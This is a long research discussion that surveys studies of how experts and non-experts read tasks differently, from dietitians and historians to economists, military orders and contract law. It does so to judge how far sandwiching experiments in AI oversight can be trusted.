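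I count this study as direct evidence that experts and lay users read the task differently, because criteria for success are part of how a person reads a task, and participants wrote many of theirs before there was any output to react to. It is weaker evidence about sandwiching scores, because it had only five people in each group and didn't test whether the criteria led them to different verdicts. The interviewers also asked participants how they themselves would want the request answered, so the lay users had no reason to consider what a dietitian would insist on. If they had known that dietitians would judge their work, they might have written different criteria.

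### Trained writers and general readers

Experts and lay judges also disagree about AI-written prose. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes for excerpts of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Three language models wrote competing excerpts, using the same instructions and 20 sample passages. For 30 of the authors, the researchers also *fine-tuned* a model, or trained it further, on the author's complete works.

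The 28 writers and 516 general readers with college degrees then judged pairs of excerpts, one by a human and one by AI, without knowing which was which. No writer judged their own excerpt. They chose which excerpt was better written and which came closer to the author's voice and style. For the second question, the readers could see the author's original passage. The table gives the share of choices that went to the AI excerpt. The figures for the fine-tuned models are the published estimates, and the others are calculated from the published odds ratios.

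| AI excerpt chosen | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Better written, ordinary models | 27% | 57% |
| Closer to the author's style, ordinary models | 29% | 51% |
| Better written, fine-tuned models | 58% | 70% |
| Closer to the author's style, fine-tuned models | 74% | 80% |

With ordinary models, the trained writers and the general readers reached opposite judgments about which excerpt was better written. In a sandwiching experiment with the trained writers as the experts, the general readers would have approved a lot of prose that the experts rejected.

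Different readings of the instructions could easily produce this result. The instructions told readers to consider coherence, fluency and effectiveness, and explained effectiveness as how well the writing achieves its goals, but did not say what those goals were. Someone trained in literary fiction may assume that they include surprise and a distinctive voice, while a general reader may want a clear passage that runs smoothly. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that general readers may have relied more on features such as grammar, clarity and flow. The trained writers were also judging work by people from the same kind of programme, who had learned much the same norms.

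A lack of skill would produce the same result as a different reading of the task. The more strongly a detection program identified an excerpt as AI writing, the less likely the trained writers were to choose it, and clichés accounted for about 16% of this effect. General readers showed no such aversion. They may have noticed the clichés and not minded, which would point to a different standard, or they may have lacked the skill to recognise them as clichés.

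The question about style gives some reason to favour the second explanation. Readers only have to say which imitation is closer to the original passage, which they can see, so the question leaves less room for different ideas of good writing. If the groups had differed only in what they valued, the gap between them should have shrunk a lot. It shrank a little, from 30 percentage points to 22, and the general readers' choices were close to chance. They apparently had trouble noticing the difference in style, although trained writers may also understand the phrase "voice and style" more precisely than other people do.

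The general readers also barely agreed with each other. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.08 on which excerpt was better written when comparing ordinary models with humans, while the trained writers scored 0.41. If the general readers had shared a lay reading of "better written", they should have agreed more. It is more accurate to say that their tastes varied, with a slight overall preference for the AI prose. The results are therefore compatible with general readers interpreting the task differently from experts, but don't show that they did.

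Judges' reasons could help separate these explanations. Chakrabarty and colleagues asked everyone to explain each choice in two or three sentences based on the text. In one case, two of the three trained readers picked out the same awkward comparison involving uncooked spaghetti. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) describes a similar experiment with three expert and five lay judges for each pair, where written reasons were collected partly to learn whether the groups disagree about what good writing is. A lay judge who quotes the spaghetti comparison and praises it has a different standard from the experts, while one who never mentions it may have missed it.

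### How librarians sort requests for information

Librarians often help people who have asked for something other than what they need, and many learn to treat working out the task as a separate step. The Big6, a widely taught research method, makes "task definition" its first step. In *The Nature and Impact of Task Definition*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Washington, Marino (2017) examined whether experts in librarianship carry out this step differently from novices.

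More than 200 online participants saw information problems in groups of three and judged which belonged together. In a further study, 30 people sorted problems and explained their choices aloud. The method comes from research on expertise in fields such as physics, where novices tend to group problems by surface features and experts by underlying structure. For instance, two requests for information might both be about diabetes, but one needs a single reliable figure and the other a comparison of conflicting studies. A novice might group them by topic, while a librarian might group the second with a question about the causes of a war, which needs the same kind of comparison.

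Marino concluded that training and experience in librarianship lead to predictable differences in how people categorise information problems, and that librarians' way of thinking is also useful outside their field. This supports the idea that experts and novices can differ before either starts looking for an answer. But sandwiching depends on what people think would count as a good answer, and the participants only classified problems. The study is therefore compatible with experts and non-experts reading tasks differently in that sense, but does not show that they do. It also fits the idea that reading a task well is itself a skill, since a librarian can group requests by the kind of search they need only if she knows what kinds of search there are.

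## The view that reading the task is part of expertise

The dietitians in Szymanski and colleagues' study wanted a model to ask about a person's eating history before it gave advice, and the lay users didn't. The dietitians presumably wanted the questions because they had seen sensible advice fail when it ignored what people actually eat. A lay user who doesn't know that this happens has no reason to want the questions. On the second view, the two groups read the request differently, but that difference also depends on what they know about patients. On the third view of the expert–novice gap, this is the normal case. People learn a field's conventions as part of learning the field, so a non-expert's misreading of the task can't be separated from their lack of knowledge.

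This view has a weak and a strong version. In the weak version, people usually learn conventions along with facts and skills, so the two tend to occur together. Experimenters could still measure them separately, as they can with height and weight, which are also correlated. In the strong version, nobody can read a task as an expert does without the expert's knowledge, so no experiment could give people the expert's reading while withholding the knowledge.

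### Where the missing requirements come from

Simon's *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973) explains how people solve problems that nobody has fully stated. A well-structured problem has, among other things, a definite test for whether a proposed solution is right. An ill-structured problem lacks such a test, or lacks a clear set of options to search through. Simon's main example is an architect designing a house. The client specifies the number of rooms and a budget, which the architect multiplies by 1.5 or 2, but most of the design is still open.

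The architect fills in the rest from memory, a piece at a time. Thinking of a house reminds him of a floor plan and a structure, the structure reminds him of the roof and the utilities, and the utilities remind him of plumbing, wiring and heating. When he gets to the heating, he recalls that it should keep the rooms at 70 degrees Fahrenheit when it is −5 outside, and that the walls lose heat at a certain rate. By then he has an ordinary calculation to do. The problem as a whole never becomes well structured, but each small part does while he works on it.

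The 70 degrees is an implicit requirement, and the rate at which the walls lose heat is a fact the architect needs to meet it. In Simon's account, the architect retrieves both from the same memory by the same process, without a separate ability to read the task. Simon also remarks that people expect a client to specify less when the architect is more distinguished, so supplying the requirements is part of an expert's job.

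This supports the weak version of the third view better than the strong one. An architect can also get a requirement from a handbook or a specialist, and a client could write the two temperatures into her brief. A builder who would never have thought of those temperatures would then know what the heating had to achieve, even if he couldn't calculate the heat loss. Simon rejected the idea that all the real work of solving a problem lies in giving it a structure. He and Allen Newell had argued that if it did, someone who faced several problems of the same kind would find only the first one hard.

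His account also allows for a mistake that fits neither of the first two views. An architect may know a criterion but never apply it, because nothing in the work brings it to mind. The reviewer of the Jinja patch could make this mistake. If asked whether the project kept a changelog, she would say yes, but nothing about the patch reminds her of it, so she approves. She would pass a test of her knowledge, but her verdict would look like that of someone who had never heard of the rule.

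### Seeing what kind of problem it is

Chi, Feltovich and Glaser's *Categorization and representation of physics problems by experts and novices* (1981) popularized the sorting method that Marino used with librarians. Novices tended to group mechanics problems about blocks on slopes together, while experts grouped problems by the principle that would solve them, such as the conservation of energy. Sorting by a principle requires having learned it, so in this sense recognizing the kind of problem depends on knowledge. But the novices knew as well as the experts that a question about a block's speed should be answered with the speed. Although the two groups would have found the answer differently, they would probably have agreed on what counted as one.

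Misreading is harder to separate from ignorance in *Imposing Structure on Linear Programming Problems* (Orlikowski and Dhar, 1986). Linear programming is a mathematical method for making some quantity, such as cost, as large or small as possible within stated limits. Two experts and three novices had to put five word problems into mathematical form. The novices had all passed at least one linear programming course, but none of their 15 attempts was correct.

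One problem was about spreading advertising over several media to reach teenagers, married couples and older people. A novice called it an advertising problem, while an expert called it a blending problem, in which each medium contributes a certain amount to a mixture, as an ingredient does. The novice also treated the money as a limit to stay within, when the task was to minimize the cost. That looks like a misreading, because staying within a budget is a different goal from spending as little as possible. But the novice had also added up people's exposure to advertisements and compared the total with a sum of money, which makes no sense however the task is read. Orlikowski and Dhar attribute both kinds of error to novices having coarser concepts than experts. With so few participants, this explanation is only tentative, but it describes how a single gap in someone's training could produce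 both a wrong answer and a wrong idea of the question.

In 1983, the psychologist James Voss and his colleagues gave people a much vaguer problem, which was to imagine that they ran the Soviet ministry of agriculture and say how they would raise crop production. Specialists on the Soviet Union began by adding constraints that the question didn't mention, such as the shortage of good farmland and the limits set by communist ideology. Students tended to go straight to solutions. Any workable plan has to account for the shortage of farmland, so a student who doesn't know about the shortage can't read that condition into the question.

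In *Lawyering in the State of Nature*, Weinstein describes a similar fusion. He compares lawyers with law students as they assess a simulated claim for disability benefits, and argues that, at the start of a case, facts and law become two ways of expressing the same ideas in an experienced lawyer's mind. She already sees the facts in terms of what the law requires, so she doesn't gather them first and then look for a rule they satisfy.

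### What nobody can write down

If an expert could write down all her conventions, a non-expert could at least read them. The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people know more than they can tell. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins divided this untold knowledge into three kinds, based on what prevents people from telling it.

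*Relational* tacit knowledge stays unstated because of how people deal with each other. They may keep it secret, fail to realise someone else needs it, or not know they have it. Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser in the early 1970s. None succeeded from published articles alone. One of the electrical leads had to be short, and some builders got this right by copying a colleague's layout, but they could state the requirement only once somebody noticed that the length mattered.

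*Somatic* tacit knowledge belongs to the body, and the usual example is balancing on a bicycle. Polanyi worked out that, for a given tilt, a cyclist steers along a curve whose sharpness is inversely proportional to the square of her speed. No one can learn to ride by following this rule, because people can't calculate that fast.

*Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a community. Collins's example is riding the same bicycle in traffic. A cyclist has to know when a driver will give way, what a glance at a junction means and how much boldness others will tolerate. These conventions vary from place to place and change over time. In Collins's view, a cyclist can learn them only by taking part in local life, and no list of rules would stay current.

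The changelog rule is relational at most, since Jinja's maintainers had already written it down. The norm for an emergency physician's one-liner is harder to classify, because it is easy to state but only in words that take expertise to apply. A doctor can tell an outsider to include the part of the history that bears on today's complaint. But the physician who faulted a summary for leaving out a heart-rhythm disorder knew that the disorder could have caused the patient's dizziness. An outsider without that knowledge could memorise the instruction and still leave the disorder out. Conventions like this are a better argument for the strong version than the bicycle examples are.

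Weinstein makes a stronger claim about his own field, law. He says students can't learn to think like lawyers just by analysing appeal judgments or imitating experienced lawyers, because the skill develops only with experience. Comparing lawyers with students can show that experienced people think differently, but it doesn't rule out that a course could have taught them to. Experts also leave things out when they describe their work, as a later section explains, so a poor written account doesn't prove that a good one is impossible.

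### Researchers outside their specialty

On the strong version of this view, reading a task and knowing the subject are the same thing, so researchers can test it by looking for people who have much of one without the other. *How experts solve a novel problem within their domain of expertise* (Schraagen, 1990) included a group with long experience of a type of task but little knowledge of the subject.

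He asked 19 people to think aloud while they planned a study for a cola manufacturer. According to his deliberately vague brief, people had complained that Coca-Cola no longer tasted as good as it used to, so the manufacturer wanted to find out exactly what people taste when they drink it. Nine participants were undergraduates who had designed one or two experiments, and three were graduate students who had designed three or four. The other seven had at least ten years' experience. Four of them specialised in sensory psychology, which includes the study of taste, and three had always worked in other areas.

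These three outsiders lacked some facts. One did not know whether tasters should eat bread, wait a minute or drink something neutral between drinks. But all three read the brief as asking for a description of the taste, and they checked that the results would be useful to the manufacturer. The task reminded many of the undergraduates of the Pepsi Challenge, a television commercial about which cola people prefer, and they often thought the question was about preference. They knew quite a lot about soft drinks, including the importance of brand image. Schraagen had chosen the subject so that everyone could understand the problem.

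The graduate students imagined the procedure step by step and corrected it about as often as the outsiders did, an average of 3.0 times compared with 3.3. They knew much of the technique, but two of the three misunderstood the question, thinking the aim was to find out how good Coca-Cola tastes. The outsiders understood the question but lacked some of the knowledge they needed to answer it.

This is only weak evidence against the strong version, because the groups were tiny and Schraagen classified everyone's remarks himself. The outsiders also knew a lot about experiments. One of them had recently studied how people perceive motorways, and he saw that the same technique could map how people perceive colas. He understood the task without knowing much about taste, but he might not have done so without knowing many experimental techniques. The outsiders' plans were also considerably worse than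 the specialists'.

Knowledge of taste did affect how people read the brief. Before planning, the specialists made an average of 10.5 remarks about the problem, compared with 5.7 for the outsiders and 2.2 for the undergraduates. One specialist wondered whether the complaints were about taste at all, and suggested traces of detergent in the bottles and poor advertising as possible causes. Another said he would begin by asking the company whether it really meant what it had asked. His doubts make the undergraduates' reading look less foolish. Customers had complained that the drink tasted worse, so a study of which cola people like best might have been useful to the manufacturer.

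### Historians and able students

Wineburg (1991), in *On the Reading of Historical Texts*, separated the two components more clearly. Eight historians and eight high-school students thought aloud as they read eight documents about the Battle of Lexington, where the American Revolutionary War began, and then ranked the documents by how trustworthy they were as historical sources. Four of the historians did not specialise in American history. The students had excellent grades and had all studied history for four years. Two of the students outscored one of the historians on a short quiz about the period.

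A historian of the Middle Ages got only a third of the quiz right, but he still noticed that a colonial leader's letter about the battle blamed the government while professing loyalty to the king. He took the letter as an attempt to win over people in England. The students mostly read for information. Historians checked who had written a document before reading it 98% of the time, while students did so 31% of the time. The historians ranked a passage from a school textbook last, below an extract from a novel, partly because it contradicted the accounts of witnesses on both sides. One student with perfect grades ranked it first, saying it was "just reporting the facts".

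The medievalist read the letter differently from the students, which suggests that the historians' advantage did not consist of facts about the Revolution. Wineburg traces the difference to beliefs about what a text is. In his view, students who don't believe a document has a hidden purpose won't look for one. This is close to saying that the two groups read the task differently, since the students seem to have thought their job was to collect information from the documents, while the historians seem to have thought theirs was to question the documents.

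But a student could have the right idea and still fail to act on it. One said that the details in the novel were unreliable, yet by the last document he had absorbed some of them into his own account of the battle. A specialist in American history nearly made the same mistake. He read a description of how the colonists had lined up, remembered that an earlier document had also described this, turned back to check and laughed when he saw that it was the novel. Like the historian, the student already knew that a novel is poor evidence, so reminding him wouldn't have taught him anything new. He lacked the historian's habit of tracing details to their source.

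Historians also struggled when they lacked facts. A specialist in Japanese history read a diary entry in which the president of Yale called the colonists "peasants", and took him for a snob. As Wineburg points out, the word could then simply mean someone who worked the land, though it was already used as an insult. She asked a historian's question, but she needed to know more about eighteenth-century English to answer it.

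A later experiment, *Reading Abraham Lincoln* (Wineburg, 1998), followed one historian as he made up for what he didn't know. He and a specialist read seven documents by Lincoln and his contemporaries to learn about Lincoln's views on race. The non-specialist was often confused, and only 31% of his remarks put the documents in context, compared with 61% of the specialist's. By the end he had reached roughly the point where the specialist had started. Non-experts in a sandwiching experiment are supposed to do much the same with a model's answers, so knowing what kind of answer the task requires may help them a great deal.

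With only two historians, however, it is hard to say what made the difference. Wineburg compares the non-specialist to a mathematician, studied by Alan Schoenfeld, who hadn't worked on geometry for years. The mathematician solved a geometry problem that college students who knew more about the topic could not. What counts as a solution to a geometry problem is normally clear, so he probably succeeded through general problem-solving skill rather than a better understanding of the task. Some of the historians' advantage may also come from general problem-solving skill.

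These studies also bear on Polanyi's and Collins's claim. A 1959 handbook for historians says that historians rely on a sort of sixth sense for telltale signs in a source. Wineburg, a psychologist, used his recordings to describe much of this sense as three habits: considering who produced a document, checking its details against other documents, and placing the event in its time and place. Since he could write these habits down, they were at least partly relational knowledge. Placing an event in its time still requires knowledge of that time, as the word "peasants" showed.

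### Contractors and maintainers

In software, the two components might be easier to separate, because a skilled programmer can be completely new to a project. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, compared outside contractors with maintainers in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). On five issues, or requests for a change to a repository, the contractors took between 5 and 18 times as long as the maintainers.

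The contractors could program, so general skill is unlikely to explain such a large difference. But five issues are too few to tell us much about software projects in general, and the comparison measures time, which doesn't show whether anyone misunderstood what the maintainers wanted. A contractor may spend hours working out the project's conventions for tests, or looking for the file that needs changing. Maintainers already know where the code is and why it looks the way it does, which would make them much faster even on a project with no conventions. METR's study of how maintainers judged AI-written patches, covered in a later section, is more relevant because it looks at why maintainers would reject a patch.

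### How far reading and knowledge come apart

The studies of researchers and historians are small, but together they suggest that knowing facts about a subject is neither enough to make someone read like an expert nor necessary for it. Able students who had studied history for four years read the documents as plain information, while a medievalist who got most of the quiz on the period wrong read them as a historian would.

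It is much less clear that anyone can read a task as an expert does without knowing how the discipline works. The outsiders in both studies had years of training in their own branch of the field, where they would have learned its conventions along with its methods. Participants in a sandwiching experiment usually know neither the conventions nor the methods. A direct test of the strong version would give a complete outsider only the expert's criteria, and none of these studies did that.

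The result of such a test would probably depend on the convention. "Add an entry to `CHANGES.rst`" gives a newcomer nearly everything she needs, and "find out what people taste, not what they like" might have redirected many of the undergraduates. "Include the history that bears on the complaint" would not much help someone without medical training, because she would have to learn a good deal of medicine before she could follow it. For conventions like this one, even the strong version of the third view is close to right.

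## Whether experts agree, and whose reading should be the standard

All three views assume that experts share a reading of the task that non-experts may miss. But if ten emergency physicians would write ten quite different one-liners for the same patient, an outsider who writes an eleventh has only differed from whichever physician scored her, not broken a convention. Several research projects have tested how far experts agree by giving many of them the same data and question.

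### Red cards in football

In *Many analysts, one data set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked 61 analysts in 29 teams whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to those with light skin. The teams reported odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. The median was 1.31, meaning the odds of a red card were 31% higher for players with the darkest skin than for those with the lightest, but the estimates ran from 0.89 to 2.93. Twenty of the 29 teams found a statistically significant positive effect. Participants' ratings of each other's analyses didn't account for the differences, and Silberzahn and colleagues concluded that even honest experts may find such variation hard to avoid.

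Not all the participants were experts. Anyone could join, and they ranged from bachelor's students to full professors. They came from several disciplines, including sociology, psychology and economics, so they did not all have the same disciplinary defaults.

In 2021 the sociologists Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl reexamined the teams' reports and argued that the question had been ambiguous, with at least four readings. Some teams took the words literally and compared how often the two groups received red cards. Most read it as a question about discrimination, meaning whether referees treat players differently because of their skin colour when everything else is equal. If dark-skinned players more often play in defence, where players commit more fouls, the resulting extra red cards count towards the answer on the literal reading, but an analyst testing for discrimination has to remove them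 by comparing players in the same position. Other teams looked for the set of variables that best predicted red cards. A few tried unorthodox methods because they knew that many others were working on the same data and wanted to add something new.

Auspurg and Brüderl then chose the discrimination reading and ran 486 versions of the analysis, covering every combination of the choices they considered reasonable, such as whether to adjust for a player's height. The median odds ratio was 1.28, close to the original. The standard deviation of the odds ratios was 0.06, compared with 0.45 among all 29 teams and 0.10 among the ten teams that had clearly studied discrimination.

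This is good evidence that most of the spread was avoidable, but weaker evidence that different readings caused it. Two teams reported odds ratios of about 2.9, and such extreme results raise a standard deviation considerably. Some of the 486 versions made almost no adjustments, which in effect answers the literal question, and their results fell within the same narrow range. In these data, choosing between the literal and discrimination readings hardly changed the answer. The extreme results must have come mostly from the other two readings, or from choices that Auspurg and Brüderl ruled out as mistakes. They also couldn't classify many teams, because most reports described a statistical method without stating the question it was meant to answer.

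Even if the experts had agreed closely, their answer could still have been wrong. Auspurg and Brüderl suspect that the apparent discrimination would disappear with better data, because the records lacked details such as how many minutes each player spent on the pitch.

### Economists with tighter instructions

Huntington-Klein and Portner (2025), in *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, tested the ambiguity explanation by having the same teams do the same task three times. They recruited people with a record in applied microeconomics, and 146 teams finished all three stages. The task was to estimate how much eligibility for DACA changed people's chance of working full time. DACA was an American programme that gave some undocumented immigrants who had arrived as children permission to work.

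In the first stage, the teams could design the analysis as they liked. In the second, the instructions specified which people to count as affected by the programme and which to compare them with. In the third, the teams also received a dataset that the organisers had cleaned. The table shows how widely the middle half of the results was spread at each stage. In the weighted figures, more precise estimates count for more.

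| Range of the middle half of results | Free choice | Shared design | Shared design and cleaned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated effect, weighted (percentage points) | 3.1 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Estimated effect, unweighted (percentage points) | 3.7 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| Number of people in the analysis | 295,187 | 29,144 | 3 |

The shared design brought the sample sizes much closer together, but the estimates spread out a little. The estimates converged only when every team had the same cleaned data, and even then the fall in variance was not statistically significant. The table also leaves out the extreme estimates. In the last stage, one team estimated that the programme lowered full-time work by 81 percentage points, and another estimated that it raised full-time work by 65.

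Huntington-Klein and Portner trace the wider spread in the second stage largely to teams that did not follow the instructions exactly. No more than about a third applied every part of the definition of the affected group. Some departures were slips. Four teams selected people who had *not* served in the military when the definition called for veterans, probably because they misread a numerical code. Other departures arose when teams applied a clear rule to the available data. The programme required people to have lived in the United States since 15 June 2007, but the teams worked with each person's year of arrival. In defining the affected group, 44 teams counted only people who arrived before 2007, while 58 also counted those who arrived during that year.

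Experts can therefore differ even when they read the task the same way. These economists had the definition in writing and still ended up with different groups of people. But one participant did misunderstand the instructions, so badly that the organisers left that person's work out of the results.

The study doesn't refute Auspurg and Brüderl, because its question was fairly exact from the start. Even in the first stage, the instructions specified a causal effect, the population and the years, and defined full-time work as usually working 35 or more hours a week. The question about red cards specified none of these.

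The study also shows which parts of the work economists have conventions for. The outcome was a yes-or-no variable, for which several methods are available, but 82% of the entries used linear regression. Researchers did not agree on control variables, the characteristics that an analysis adjusts for. The 435 entries contained 333 different sets of controls, and 64% of the entries used a set that nobody else had chosen. Huntington-Klein and Portner conclude that researchers tended to follow a standard approach where one existed and diverged where none did. An expert could therefore disagree with a novice's unusual set of controls, but couldn't say that she had missed a convention.

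Experts' conventions can also differ from written guidance. The organisation that distributes the data recommends weighting people to correct for how the survey sampled them, but only 25% of the entries did so. A careful outsider who followed the guidance would have done something different from most of the experts.

### What the commander would have done

Armies depend on people acting sensibly on incomplete instructions. Many Western officers learn to state a *commander's intent*, a short account of an operation's purpose, so that subordinates can decide what to do when the plan no longer fits. *Mission Command* (Stewart, 2009) reviews an experiment in which Lawrence Shattuck, a US Army officer who taught at West Point, tested how well this works.

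Four battalion commanders wrote orders for a simulated battle, and the four company commanders in each battalion wrote their own orders to fit. The researchers then invented two changes to each battalion's situation. In one, the companies could no longer carry out their mission, and in the other they had completed it easily and had to decide what to do next. Each battalion commander said how he expected his company commanders to respond, and then judged their actual responses against his own.

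This gave 32 responses, and the battalion commanders judged that 17 matched. The researchers discounted six of the 17. In three, the company commander made the expected decision only because he misunderstood the situation. In the other three, his decision differed substantially from his superior's, but the superior accepted it because the company commander was "thinking along the right lines". That left 11 matches out of 32, or about a third. The company commanders had served under their superiors for anything from a week to 21 months, and those who had served longer did not clearly do better.

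Stewart points out that the commanders were comparing each response with their own solution. Nobody asked them whether it fell within their intent, and some of the 15 responses they rejected might have. The same objection applies to the last three responses that the researchers discounted. If a commander accepts a different solution after seeing it, his acceptance is probably better evidence of his intent than the solution he first had in mind. The low figure may therefore reflect the strictness of the comparison as much as misunderstanding. However, some company commanders clearly did misjudge the situation, and in some cases the two ranks defined terms such as "delay" differently.

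Armies also seem to differ in how they expect officers to read an order. Stewart describes a survey that asked 30 British and 30 American officers what mattered most to them as commanders: their task, its purpose, or the intent of the commander above them. Over 80% of the British officers chose the intent, and none chose the task. Among the Americans, 40% chose the intent, and the rest split about equally between task and purpose. Stewart calls any interpretation of this speculative. But if the difference is real, an officer could follow his own army's convention and still disappoint a commander from another army.

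Stewart's distinction applies to sandwiching experiments, where an expert can judge a result by whether it is what she would have produced or by whether it is acceptable. She will find more errors by the first standard, so the non-experts will look worse even though their work is the same.

### Convention or habit

Automated tests can have the same fault. SWE-bench Pro is a set of programming tasks that AI developers have used to measure progress. Each task is based on a past change to a real project, and a model has to write code that passes tests it cannot see. The developers who made that change often wrote the tests, so the tests may check for details specific to their solution.

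In July 2026 OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of the 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 as suspicious. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken, or 27.4% of the 731. Experienced software engineers, five to a task, reviewed the same 286 and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall, and it has withdrawn its earlier recommendation of the benchmark.

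Two of the faults it found concern unstated requirements. Some tests are too strict and enforce implementation details that the description never mentions. For example, a test might call a new function by the name the original developer gave it, so a patch that gives an equally good function another name would fail. In other tasks, the description omits a requirement that the tests enforce and that a programmer could not reasonably infer. OpenAI's agents had access to each project's code so they could separate this second fault from ordinary ambiguity, which a programmer can often resolve by studying the nearby code and the project's conventions.

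Unlike an author's habit, a convention leaves traces in other people's work, where a competent person with access could find it. Someone could have inferred the repair in Tiktoken from the existing code, but nobody could have inferred the name a developer would give a function that did not exist yet. The distinction still depends on the reader's expertise, because an outsider may be unable to infer a requirement that an experienced engineer could infer with the same access.

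A faulty standard can also hide failures. The best models pass 80.3% of the public tasks, which is more than the share that are sound, so they must be passing some of the broken ones. Some tests accept incomplete work. The engineers chose this as the most common problem for 9.4% of the collection, and the agents for 4.1%.

A human expert's verdict may reflect habits too. In METR's study of maintainers' judgements (covered in a later section), maintainers accepted only 68% of a set of patches that their projects had already merged. One expert's rejection is therefore weak evidence that a non-expert has broken a convention. The evidence is much stronger if several experts judge the work separately and most reject it for the same reason. The trained writers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment often disagreed with each other about literary prose, so a lay reader who disagreed with one of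 them may have agreed with another.

### Customs of the trade

Even when most experts agree on a convention, that doesn't settle whether someone who has never heard of it should have to follow it. Courts have long dealt with this question, because buyers and sellers also leave a great deal unsaid.

In the United States, section 1-303 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which the states enact in their own versions, covers unstated trade conventions. New York's version, *Course of Performance, Course of Dealing, and Usage of Trade* (New York State Senate, 2014), defines a *usage of trade* as a practice that people in a place, vocation or trade observe so regularly that others are justified in expecting it. Such a usage can add to an agreement or change what its words mean. But its existence and scope "must be proved as facts", and a party who wants to rely on it has to give the other side fair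 notice.

The Code has separate terms for the habits of particular people. A *course of dealing* is how the same two parties behaved in earlier transactions, and a *course of performance* is how they have repeatedly behaved under the present contract. Suppose a baker has always given one café thirteen rolls when it orders a dozen. The café can expect thirteen next time, but a new customer can't unless other bakers do the same. Clark's common ground likewise comes from both shared experience and shared communities.

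When these sources conflict, the express words of the agreement come first, followed by the course of performance, the course of dealing and then the usage of trade. The same order would make sense for instructions to an AI model. If a user says she doesn't want a changelog entry, or has already turned one down twice, that is better evidence of what she wants than the customs of Python projects.

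A usage binds people in the trade and outsiders who know or should know of it. A poultry case older than New York's current text shows what happens when one party is new to the trade. In *Frigaliment Importing Co., Ltd., v. B.N.S. International Sales Corp*, Judge Henry Friendly (1960) wrote, "The issue is, what is chicken?" The Swiss company Frigaliment had ordered chicken from B.N.S., a New York seller that had recently entered the poultry business, and received older birds fit for stewing. Frigaliment said that "chicken" meant a young bird suitable for broiling and frying. B.N.S. said that it meant any chicken that met the contract's weight and quality specifications.

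Casebriefs' *Frigaliment Importing Co. v. B.N.S. International Sales Corp* explains that when a party outside the trade disputes the meaning of a trade term, the party inside the trade must show that the outsider knew the usage, or that it was so widespread that he should have known it. Frigaliment could not produce enough evidence for its narrower meaning, and the judge dismissed its claim.

A non-expert in a sandwiching experiment is in much the same position as B.N.S. She is working in a field that isn't hers, and someone from that field will judge her result by its customs. If the rules of the experiment also bar her from reading anything experts have written, it is hard to argue that she should have known those customs. By the standard in *Frigaliment*, before counting her verdict as an error, the experimenters would have to prove that the convention exists and that she had a fair chance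 to learn it.

The comparison is limited, because a court must decide which of two parties bears a loss. A patient who reads advice that lacks an essential warning is in danger whether or not the person who approved the advice could have known that doctors include one. The law of trade usage is therefore a better guide to what we can fairly conclude about the non-expert than to whether her work is good enough to use.

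### Instructions as incomplete contracts

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield apply ideas about contracts to AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). Designers often specify what they want from an AI system as a reward function, a formula that scores the system's behaviour. The *alignment problem* arises because the formula differs from what people value. Economists know a similar problem from employment and trade, where one person acts on another's behalf under a contract that doesn't cover everything.

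A complete contract would specify what to do in every possible situation. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) explains why nobody can write one for a language model. The designers would have to define the right action and reward for every pair of input and output, and the world is too complex for them to list them all. They would also find it hard to express human values as a reward, even for the situations they foresee.

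Contracts between people work despite being incomplete because law and culture supply implied terms. A removal firm paid to empty a flat by noon won't throw the furniture out of the window, even if the contract doesn't prohibit it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI researchers should study how people connect an incomplete agreement to these outside norms, and build systems that can do the same. On this account, longer instructions can't solve the whole problem, because an instruction only works when the reader can draw on norms that it doesn't contain.

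This is a strong argument that a model should fill gaps from outside the instruction, but it doesn't settle which norms the model should use. In the furniture case, the landlord and the firm both belong to a society that disapproves of throwing wardrobes into the street. But when somebody asks whether a breakfast cereal is a good choice, dietitians' customs and ordinary shoppers' expectations both lie outside the instruction, and they lead to different answers.

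### Why the expert's reading might bind

People usually go to an expert because they can't specify everything themselves. Simon's client relies on the architect to add requirements she would never have thought of. If he built only what the brief mentioned and the heating failed in January, she could reasonably complain.

Many conventions also serve purposes the user already has. The dietitians' questions about eating history, for instance, would help the person who asked about cereal cut down on added sugar. In a case like this, the expert keeps the user's aim and applies her greater knowledge of what it requires.

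Other conventions protect people who never saw the instruction. A user who adds an option to Jinja may not care about the changelog, but thousands of programmers may read it before they upgrade, so she can't decide for them that it doesn't need an entry.

For a sandwiching experiment, this position means keeping the experts' verdict, including its unstated requirements, as the reference judgement. The verdict would need to be more than one person's opinion, so experimenters could ask several experts to judge each result separately and count a requirement only when most of them would reject work that lacks it. They could also record the reason for each rejection, so that a missing changelog entry can be distinguished from broken code in the data.

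### Why the user's reading might count instead

The strongest argument against using experts' reading as the standard is that the task belongs to the user. If she wants a plain list of a cereal's ingredients and understands the list's limits, a dietitian's idea of a good consultation is irrelevant. Professionals may also keep a convention out of habit, or because it helps them recognise each other's work, and it may do little for anyone else.

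In the experiment on literary prose, trained writers mostly rejected the ordinary AI models' excerpts, while general readers slightly preferred them, so the result can depend heavily on whose judgment is the standard. The trained writers' verdict would be a poor measure of success if a publisher wanted a pleasant story for a general audience, but a better one if she were choosing work for a literary magazine. She might give the same instruction, to write a good story, in both cases.

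An experiment that followed the user's reading would have her state her aims before she saw any output. The experts would then judge whether the result achieved those aims, using their knowledge of the subject but not adding criteria of their own. A dietitian would still mark the advice down for getting the sugar content wrong or for leaving the person eating as much sugar as before, but not just because it included no questions. Any remaining gap would be much better evidence of missing knowledge, since both sides would be working to the same criteria.

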